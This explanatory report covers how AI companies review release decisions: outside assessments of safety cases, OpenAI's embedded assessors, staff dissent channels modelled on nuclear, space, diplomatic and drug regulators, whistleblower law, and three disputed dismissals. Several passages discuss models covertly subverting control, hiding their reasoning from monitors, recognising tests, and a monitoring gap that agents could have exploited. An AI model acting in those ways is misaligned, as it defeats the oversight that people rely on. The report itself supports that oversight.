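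METR also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but warned that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results, and recommended a deeper investigation. Its review of another Anthropic report found the mistake in the staff survey described in the section on collecting judgements. In these cases METR corrected or weakened particular claims without overturning the conclusion. This may be because Anthropic's conclusions were sound, but it may also be because a reviewer who starts from the developer's case seldom reaches a very different conclusion.

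The pilot came too late to affect the original release of Claude Opus 4, which had been in public use since May 2025. Outside reviews under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy can also come after management has made its decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. A review that meets both deadlines can therefore appear 37 days after the board received the report.

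Late criticism can still have some effect, because Anthropic can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, and a public objection may influence the next release. But it has less influence on a launch than the same objection would have had a month earlier, because customers already depend on the model and an executive would have to reverse a decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust look at a report, and may later require this. Even then, the reviews could influence the two executives' decision only if they were finished before it was made. The informal comments that Anthropic usually seeks from trusted outsiders do reach the executives in time, but the policy's detailed rules on independence and publication do not apply to them.

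The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with its staff. The reviewers should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They comment on both the argument and the public redactions, and they can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

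The policy requires a full outside review only when the trust asks for one, or when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. The policy does not require the company to answer the reviewers' objections.

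### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would work towards safety cases for its training runs. Two months later it opened its offices to four organisations, under a programme described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, but the four organisations have quite different jobs.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it contributes | Notable limit |
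|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Tests four claims that a safety case could use | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Looks for failures that the company's tests and monitoring missed | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
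| Transluce | The quality and coverage of tests that OpenAI runs after training | Checks whether the evidence can support the claims | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Helps staff find and correct faults | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to red-teaming a safety argument. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert control, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The last question affects the third, because the absence of known attempts is much weaker evidence if models can hide their reasoning. None of the four assignments covers the whole case for releasing a particular model.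 A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results affect release decisions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI will give them relevant code and data, training results and access to unfinished versions of models. It may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

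Transluce has six weeks from early December for its embedded assessment at OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing, equipment and office space.

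A dispute about access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't help, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings. That access is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because it gives people above the chief executive evidence that his staff have not edited. It will be less valuable if the committee lacks the staff to follow up, as critics of OpenAI's board suspect.

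OpenAI can ask both organisations to remove confidential information from their public reports. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from making such a request simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce can similarly describe the effect of restrictions. These terms are better than earlier ones. Contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, they agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and could not independently disclose redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

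The attestation rule is harder to defend. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that OpenAI switched off part of its monitoring for two weekends. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule stops an assessor from publishing gossip or a misunderstanding as a finding. However, outsiders most need conversations to learn facts that no log contains, and the rule lets the company decide whether an assessor can publish them.

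An employee with doubts also has little chance of raising them in confidence. The US public broadcaster NPR reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, which the next section covers, makes it riskier for an employee to let the company know about such a conversation.

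Critics judge the programme mainly against Sam Altman's promise on September 12 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

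Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. The company also said that the field has no standards for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. AI companies set such limits out of a legitimate concern that an evaluator who sees their methods could take them to a competitor.

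The programme improves on OpenAI's earlier contracts but falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by thezvi, takes a similar, mixed view of the programme. He called METR's assignment extremely narrow but considered the collaborations reasonable in themselves.

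A dispute about scope began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could hardly assess one of the four claims it came to examine, which concerns whether models have tried to subvert control during internal use. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, so its reports should help settle the dispute.

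### Do such teams improve decisions?

Independent reviewers have changed some safety work at AI companies. Outside comments changed the gpt-oss experiments, and METR's questions exposed a misunderstanding at Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses during the summer pilot at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. METR's November assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research also led to public calls for new regulation.

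Examples of an argument red team stopping or delaying a release are harder to find. Most of the known findings led to better methods, repairs or more careful wording. Companies may also change their plans after a private warning without outsiders knowing. So the evidence supports the claim that these teams find real errors, but there is little evidence of how often they change a decision to launch.

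An independent review led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change its official position on reactor risk. In 1975 the Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated that reactor accidents were a very small risk to the public. An independent group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study's methods were valuable but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The reviewers had not predicted that accident, but they had correctly told the Commission that the risk was less certain than the study claimed. Their report came three years after the study, when many people had already relied on it.

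An independent reviewer can also do harm by making a weak argument look credible. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. QinetiQ had supported the safety case without properly checking it or reading the reports. Haddon-Cave thought that a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. When a safety case names an outside organisation, a review body should therefore ask which claims that organisation tried to defeat, and how.

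AI evaluators have had trouble getting enough time. METR complained in 2025 that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini compared with an earlier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Both accounts can be true, because an assessor can receive an early version and still have too few days to study it.

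The best evidence on how dependence affects auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

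The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. A smoke measurement also has a correct value that someone can check the next day, while reviewers of an AI safety case often disagree about matters of judgement. The incentives are still similar. Even an evaluator that takes no money from an AI company needs the company's permission to return, and a harsh report may put that permission at risk. A board committee could reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewers itself, fixing their access for several years and paying a second team to recheck a random sample of their findings.

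## Channels for staff who disagree

Many of the people who know most about a model's weaknesses are staff who ran a test or built part of the monitoring, but who aren't on the review body or an outside team. If they raise a concern and their manager disagrees, a dissent channel gives them a formal way to take the objection above or outside their own line of management. What the channel must do depends on the kind of objection.

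Suppose an engineer thinks Kestrel, the invented model from the earlier sections, should not go on sale while its monitoring misses 4% of attacks. She is contesting a judgement, and she needs someone with authority to reconsider it before the launch. Her colleagues may have followed every rule, so there may be nothing to investigate. If she finds that staff skipped a test the company's safety framework requires, she is reporting a broken rule, and someone has to establish what happened, even if that takes months. If she goes to a regulator, a journalist or an outside researcher, she is disclosing information outside the company, and it matters whom the law allows her to tell and which secrets she reveals.

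AI companies have built their channels mainly for reports of broken rules, but people who argue about a release usually disagree about a judgement. The testers who thought OpenAI's 2025 update felt off did not allege a breach. As far as is known, two OpenAI employees whose emails the New York Times saw did not allege one either. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that they warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

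The executives responded to the warning. They weighed it against the schedule and chose the schedule, and no procedure required them to justify that choice to anyone else. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company has internal channels for reporting safety issues. A channel for reporting breaches would have helped these two employees only if a rule had specified how closely the company must monitor a test.

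### Nuclear regulation: before and after the signature

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has two procedures for staff who contest a judgement. Non-concurrence applies to a document that a manager has not yet signed, such as the safety evaluation behind a licence:

1. An employee who worked on the document, or whose approval it needs, declines to concur and writes down the reasons, along with any change that would resolve them.
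2. The employee's supervisor and the manager responsible for the document discuss the objection with the employee and respond in writing.
3. The objection and the responses go with the document to the manager who will sign it.
4. That manager decides whether to change the document and explains the outcome. The employee can ask the agency to publish the exchange.

The deadline comes from the document itself, since the manager has to deal with the objection before signing. The weakness is that the person who answers is often the one whose decision the employee contests. The NRC therefore also has a Differing Professional Opinion programme, which provides an independent review of positions the agency has already adopted:

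1. The employee sends a written opinion to the programme's manager, who checks that it qualifies.
2. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the issue. The employee can suggest names for one of the seats.
3. The panel interviews the employee, studies the question and reports to the director of the office concerned, who makes the decision. The agency aims to finish within about 120 days.
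4. The employee can appeal to the NRC's most senior staff executive or, if the office reports directly to the commissioners, to them.

Michael Peck, formerly the lead inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the NRC was letting the plant run without proof that its equipment could withstand the shaking that newly studied earthquake faults might cause. After an unsuccessful non-concurrence, he filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. The agency decided against him in May 2014 and rejected his appeal that September. The reactors ran throughout those 14 months. That pace may be tolerable for a plant with decades of operation ahead of it, but an AI company may have replaced the disputed model by then.

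Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file only a handful of formal dissenting opinions in most years, and fear may be one reason. A 2018 internal study of reprisals reported that, among people surveyed after filing one, 75% said they had then received a lower performance appraisal, 63% said managers had excluded them from work, and 25% said they had missed a promotion. These percentages match six, five and two people out of eight, so they may be based on very few answers, and appraisals can fall for other reasons. In 2016, seven NRC engineers bypassed the internal procedures and filed a public petition as private citizens, which the agency had to answer. They were worried about an electrical fault that could disable safety systems at most US reactors.

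### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven crew, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the shuttle was still in orbit, engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing, but the mission's managers did not pursue the request. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded email of protest but never sent it to those managers. He later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Research on employee silence had identified an unspoken belief that staff should not do so.

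NASA's project rules now let people like Rocha take a disagreement to higher management. A team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent, which NASA reserves for disagreements important enough to need a higher-level decision. The two sides then write a joint memo with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told about it. Whoever decides must give the dissenter a written answer. A dissenter who is not satisfied can repeat the process one level higher, as far as the head of NASA. Under the rules, the decision should be timely, but there is no fixed deadline. In an urgent case, the two sides can present their arguments orally and do the paperwork later.

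A joint memo is useful in a release review. If Kestrel's engineer and the product manager had to agree on one page of facts, they might find that they both accept the 4% figure and disagree only about how much harm the missed attacks could do. The final decider could then ask about the harm and skip the argument about the measurement.

NASA also created technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who do not depend on a project's managers for their money or their careers. In June 2006, two such officials, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their "no-go" on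 the launch paperwork but did not take the matter further, because they thought the danger was more to the shuttle than to the crew.

Discovery returned safely, but that does not show who was right, because a launch with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster succeeds 98% of the time. Unlike the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger, though, Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why.

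Those two dissenters were among the most senior people in the agency, and a rule may help a junior engineer less. A consulting firm that surveyed NASA's culture for the agency in 2004 found that open communication was not yet the norm and that people did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. NASA does not regularly publish how many formal dissents it receives or how many succeed, so outsiders cannot tell how much this has changed.

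### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for staff who disagree with foreign policy. The channel is explicitly for contesting judgements, and under the department's rules allegations of misconduct or mismanagement go elsewhere, for example to its inspector general. Employees send their messages to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers, who pass them to the Secretary and other top officials. The advisers acknowledge each message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Employees have no right of appeal.

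In 2016, officials said the US State Department's Dissent Channel usually received four or five messages a year, though a single message can have many signatures. That June, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and the policy did not change. In January 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message opposing President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. The rules forbid reprisals, yet the White House press secretary said publicly that the signatories should "either get with the program or they can go". There are no good figures on how many dissenters are later punished, because a diplomat who gets a dull posting can rarely prove the reason.

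The time allowed for a reply would have been too long for one of the channel's best-known messages. On July 13, 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up evacuations. Kabul fell 23 working days later, on August 15. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said that he had read the message and responded to it. He did not wait for the deadline, but under the rules he could have replied after the city had fallen.

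| | Who receives the objection | Deadline | Who must answer | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | The manager about to sign the document | Before the signature | That manager | A differing professional opinion |
| NRC differing professional opinion | The programme's manager, then a panel | About 120 days (a target) | The director of the office concerned | The top staff executive or the commissioners |
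| NASA formal dissent | The next level of management | "Timely"; oral if urgent | The manager at that level | Level by level to the head of NASA |
| State Department Dissent Channel | The Policy Planning Staff, for the Secretary | Normally 30 to 60 working days | The Policy Planning Staff | None |

### The eteplirsen appeal

The closest parallel to a disputed AI release comes from the FDA. In 2016 it had to decide whether to approve eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease gradually destroys the muscles of boys who cannot make enough of a protein called dystrophin, and most die young. The main study by Sarepta, the manufacturer, had 12 boys. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, the FDA could let Sarepta sell the drug if an increase in dystrophin was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit.

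In 12 patients from a later trial, average dystrophin rose only from 0.16% to 0.44% of the healthy level after 48 weeks. The FDA's reviewers thought this was far too little to help. The outside advisory committee voted seven to six that the evidence did not support accelerated approval. Parents and patients testified that the boys were walking for longer than expected. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, thought that even small amounts of dystrophin could plausibly help and that the law allowed flexibility for a fatal disease without good treatments. On July 14 she overruled her staff and decided to approve the drug.

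Ellis Unger, who headed the office that had reviewed eteplirsen, appealed four days later. The FDA has a board for scientific disputes, which mainly examines whether the agency considered the dissenting view properly. The acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, chaired it. She reported in August that Woodcock had been unusually involved from an early stage and had made her intention to approve clear before the reviewers finished. Borio also doubted the evidence, and warned that approval could encourage other companies to apply before they had done the research.

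The dispute then went to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf. On September 16 he let Woodcock's decision to approve eteplirsen stand, deferring to her judgement on whether the dystrophin result was good enough. The FDA approved the drug three days later and published the documents, including Unger's appeal and Borio's criticisms.

Unger lost his appeal, but the FDA held the approval for about two months until the commissioner had answered him. People outside the drug centre examined his argument, and anyone can now read it. The weak point was the final decision, in which Califf largely deferred to the scientific judgement by Woodcock that Unger was contesting. If the person who hears an appeal always defers to the original decider on matters of substance, staff can win only by showing that someone broke the procedure, even when their disagreement is about the science.

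Later events supported the reviewers' doubts about the evidence but did not prove that the drug doesn't work. The European Union's regulator refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. The FDA had approved the drug on the condition that Sarepta run another trial to confirm the benefit and report on it by 2021. In the autumn of 2025 Sarepta still had no results, nine years after the drug went on sale. An AI company that releases a model on the promise of later tests could end up in the same position, with customers depending on the model and less pressure to finish the tests.

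### Company policies

Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy) lets employees report a suspected breach to any of several recipients. A report that accuses the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to a member of the board instead. The board gets an update every quarter. In March 2026 Anthropic posted a version that added further reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation. The informal option is useful to someone who is unsure whether a skipped test broke a rule and does not want to accuse a colleague.

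Anthropic has rewritten its scaling policy, which now relies less on fixed safety levels and more on a strong argument that risks are low. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. Two employees of the same developer may also differ greatly. With fewer fixed rules, an objection to a release is less likely to involve a breach and more likely to concern a judgement, so the noncompliance policy covers a smaller share of what staff might want to contest.

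OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy lets employees report suspected violations of law or company policy, including through an anonymous hotline. The Preparedness Framework also directs people to this policy if they have concerns about how the company carries out the framework. That wording could cover a complaint that nine days was too little time for testing. But in the framework OpenAI promises to investigate possible noncompliance and correct it, not to reconsider a judgement about residual risk before a launch.

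OpenAI published the policy after a dispute in 2024 about whether its contracts stopped staff from speaking to the authorities. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. In a letter that summer, US senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether the company followed these practices itself.

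### Whistleblower law in California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or what they have reasonable cause to believe is "a specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The second ground does not require a broken rule, so it could protect someone who disagrees with a judgement, provided the danger is specific and substantial.

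The law also protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal route, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any who are accused. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The law does not list journalists or independent researchers as recipients, and monthly updates and quarterly briefings are too infrequent to help much in the week before a launch.

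The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers can also report directly to a public authority, and can go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive protects more people than SB 53 does and lets them report to a wider range of recipients. But it applies to breaches of EU law, so an employee who believes that a lawful release is unwise may get no protection from it.

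The American protections may not last. Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of the main AI laws passed by California, Illinois and New York. The bill's final wording would determine whether the whistleblower protections in those laws survive.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on ways to keep AI systems under human control. Korbak and Balesni led an influential 2025 paper, with Wang as a co-author, on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. They argued that AI companies should preserve this rare chance to see how a model reaches a decision. Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, *The signal chats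 that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

During the summer, Balesni campaigned inside OpenAI for an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt worked on that investigation under contract to METR, and he and Korbak communicated through OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

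On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of those questioned had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in separate meetings held at the same time. All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

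The reasons they say they heard were not the same:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access, she had asked it to remove it, and she reported the mistake at once |

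Korbak wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes a post in which Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual."

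On October 8 the three fired researchers published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to support open discussion between its researchers and the wider safety field. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

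OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In the statement, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal especially unclear.

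### The motive and the effect

The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. It favours the researchers in that the reasons they report are vague and varied, and at least two of them concern contacts that seem to have been part of their work. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his reply that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

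OpenAI has a real interest in protecting the design of its models, and most security teams would worry about disappearing messages sent to a suspected recipient of leaks. Korbak answers that using disappearing messages is good security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI also has a plausible reason for saying little, since employers often keep personnel matters private. But its silence prevents outsiders from checking its central claim, that it found something worse than the letter describes.

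No published finding by a court, regulator or independent investigator has resolved the dispute. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on October 29 what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers wanted answers by November 13. Their letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", which is their own description and not the result of an inquiry.

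The dismissals may also have discouraged other staff from speaking up. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with their former employer, and no survey shows how many employees feel this way. But the dismissals could plausibly have this effect even if they were all justified. An employee who sees three prominent critics leave on one day, and does not know which rule they broke, cannot tell which of her own conversations are safe, so she has reason to say less.

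OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing anything about the three by publishing the rules they asked for on outside contacts. This is more urgent now that the embedded assessors' work depends partly on what employees are willing to tell them.

### Designing a channel for releases

A release review body needs a channel for disputing judgements as well as one for reporting breaches. The two should have separate forms and recipients, so that an engineer who thinks a risk is too high can say so without accusing anyone of misconduct.

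Anonymity protects people best when they report a breach that others can verify. An investigator who learns that staff skipped a test can look for the results without knowing who complained. A disagreement about judgement usually needs a conversation, and its content may reveal who wrote it. If only four people have read the log that Kestrel's engineer cites, her manager has a one-in-four chance of guessing who she is. A go-between who knows her name, such as an ombudsman, would work better, because they can put the decider's questions to her and pass on her answers. She should be able to give her name later if she thinks it would make her objection more persuasive.

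The recipient of an objection should be outside the objector's line of management and have the power to delay the launch. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee has that power. At Anthropic, a director or a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could receive objections, but the company would have to give them the power to delay a launch. The eteplirsen appeal suggests that the recipient must also form a view on the substance of the objection. A director without technical knowledge could get help from two specialists who did not work on the model, one of them chosen by the objector, much as the NRC lets employees suggest a panel member. The rules should also say explicitly that contacting this recipient, with confidential evidence attached, is never a breach of company policy.

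None of the government deadlines would suit an AI company that prepares a launch in weeks. A workable timetable would count back from the decision:

| Working days before the decision | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | Everyone who produced evidence receives the safety case and the proposed decision |
| 6 | Written objections are due |
| 4 | The managers responsible reply in writing |
| 3 | An objector who rejects the reply can appeal to the outside recipient |
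| 1 | The recipient decides the appeal or puts a hold on the launch, with an end date |

New test results after the sixth day would reopen the objection period for the issues they concern. Under this timetable, an objection alone does not delay a launch, because the company considers it while other preparations continue. Only the recipient can impose a hold, and a decision is due by the end date. These limits address a concern companies may have that one stubborn employee could block every launch.

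The written answer should state which facts the two sides agree on, why the decider accepts the remaining risk, and what later evidence would show that the objector was right. It goes into the decision record with any minority statement, which the next section discusses. If the company later wants to dismiss someone who has used the channel, it should likewise give them specific reasons in writing. For a year after the objection, a director should check those reasons against the evidence before a dismissal takes effect. This check would delay the dismissal of an employee who really had leaked secrets by a few days, but would not prevent it. A director could then tell the remaining staff that someone outside management had checked the reasons, without revealing them.

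## Deciding, recording objections and checking the result

Members of a review body may still disagree after considering two rounds of estimates, an outside team's findings and several objections from staff. The outcome then depends on the decision rule, which sets who can approve a release and who can stop one. A company should choose this rule before a launch is in dispute, because after that everyone knows which rule favours their side.

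### Who can stop a release

| Rule | What it takes to stop a release | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to one executive | The executive accepts the objection | It is fast, and one person answers for the result | Objectors who fail to persuade have no other power |
| Majority vote | Four of seven members | No single person can dominate | A danger that only one specialist understands loses the vote |
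| Hold by a few members | Two of seven, for example, until someone answers them | A minority can make the executive respond | Some holds will be false alarms |
| Veto by one officer | The officer withholds approval | Everyone knows whom to convince | It depends on one person's knowledge and nerve |
| Board approval | The directors refuse | The decision leaves management's hands | Part-time directors depend on what management sends them |

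Leaving the decision to one person, as OpenAI does, is fast, avoids deadlock and makes it clear who is responsible, whereas members of a group that votes can each blame the others. Members who only advise may also speak more freely, because a passing doubt will not block a release.

An executive who only has to hear advice can ignore an objection without explaining why. If members of the review body can place a hold on a release, the executive remains accountable for the decision but must first answer the objection in writing or persuade a higher body, such as a board committee, to lift the hold. A company that allows holds must decide how many members it takes to impose one.

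### How many objectors a hold should need

Suppose seven reviewers examine a model independently. If it has a serious defect, each has a 30% chance of spotting it, and if it is sound, each has a 5% chance of objecting by mistake. The chance that all seven miss a real defect is 0.7⁷, or 8.2%, so at least one objects in 91.8% of cases. The chance that exactly one spots it is 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or 24.7%, so two or more spot it in 67.1% of cases. The same calculation with 0.05 in place of 0.3 gives the chance of stopping a sound model by mistake.

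| Objectors needed | Defects caught, independent reviewers | Defects caught, shared blind spot | Sound models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 49.9% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 67.1% | 49.1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 45.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 (a majority) | 12.6% | 35.5% | 0.02% |

With independent reviewers, a majority vote catches fewer than half as many defects as one reviewer working alone. A majority does better than an individual when each member is more likely to be right than wrong, but here most members miss the defect and outvote the few who found it. In a real meeting, those few could show the others what they had found, so a vote after a good discussion should catch more than 12.6% of defects.

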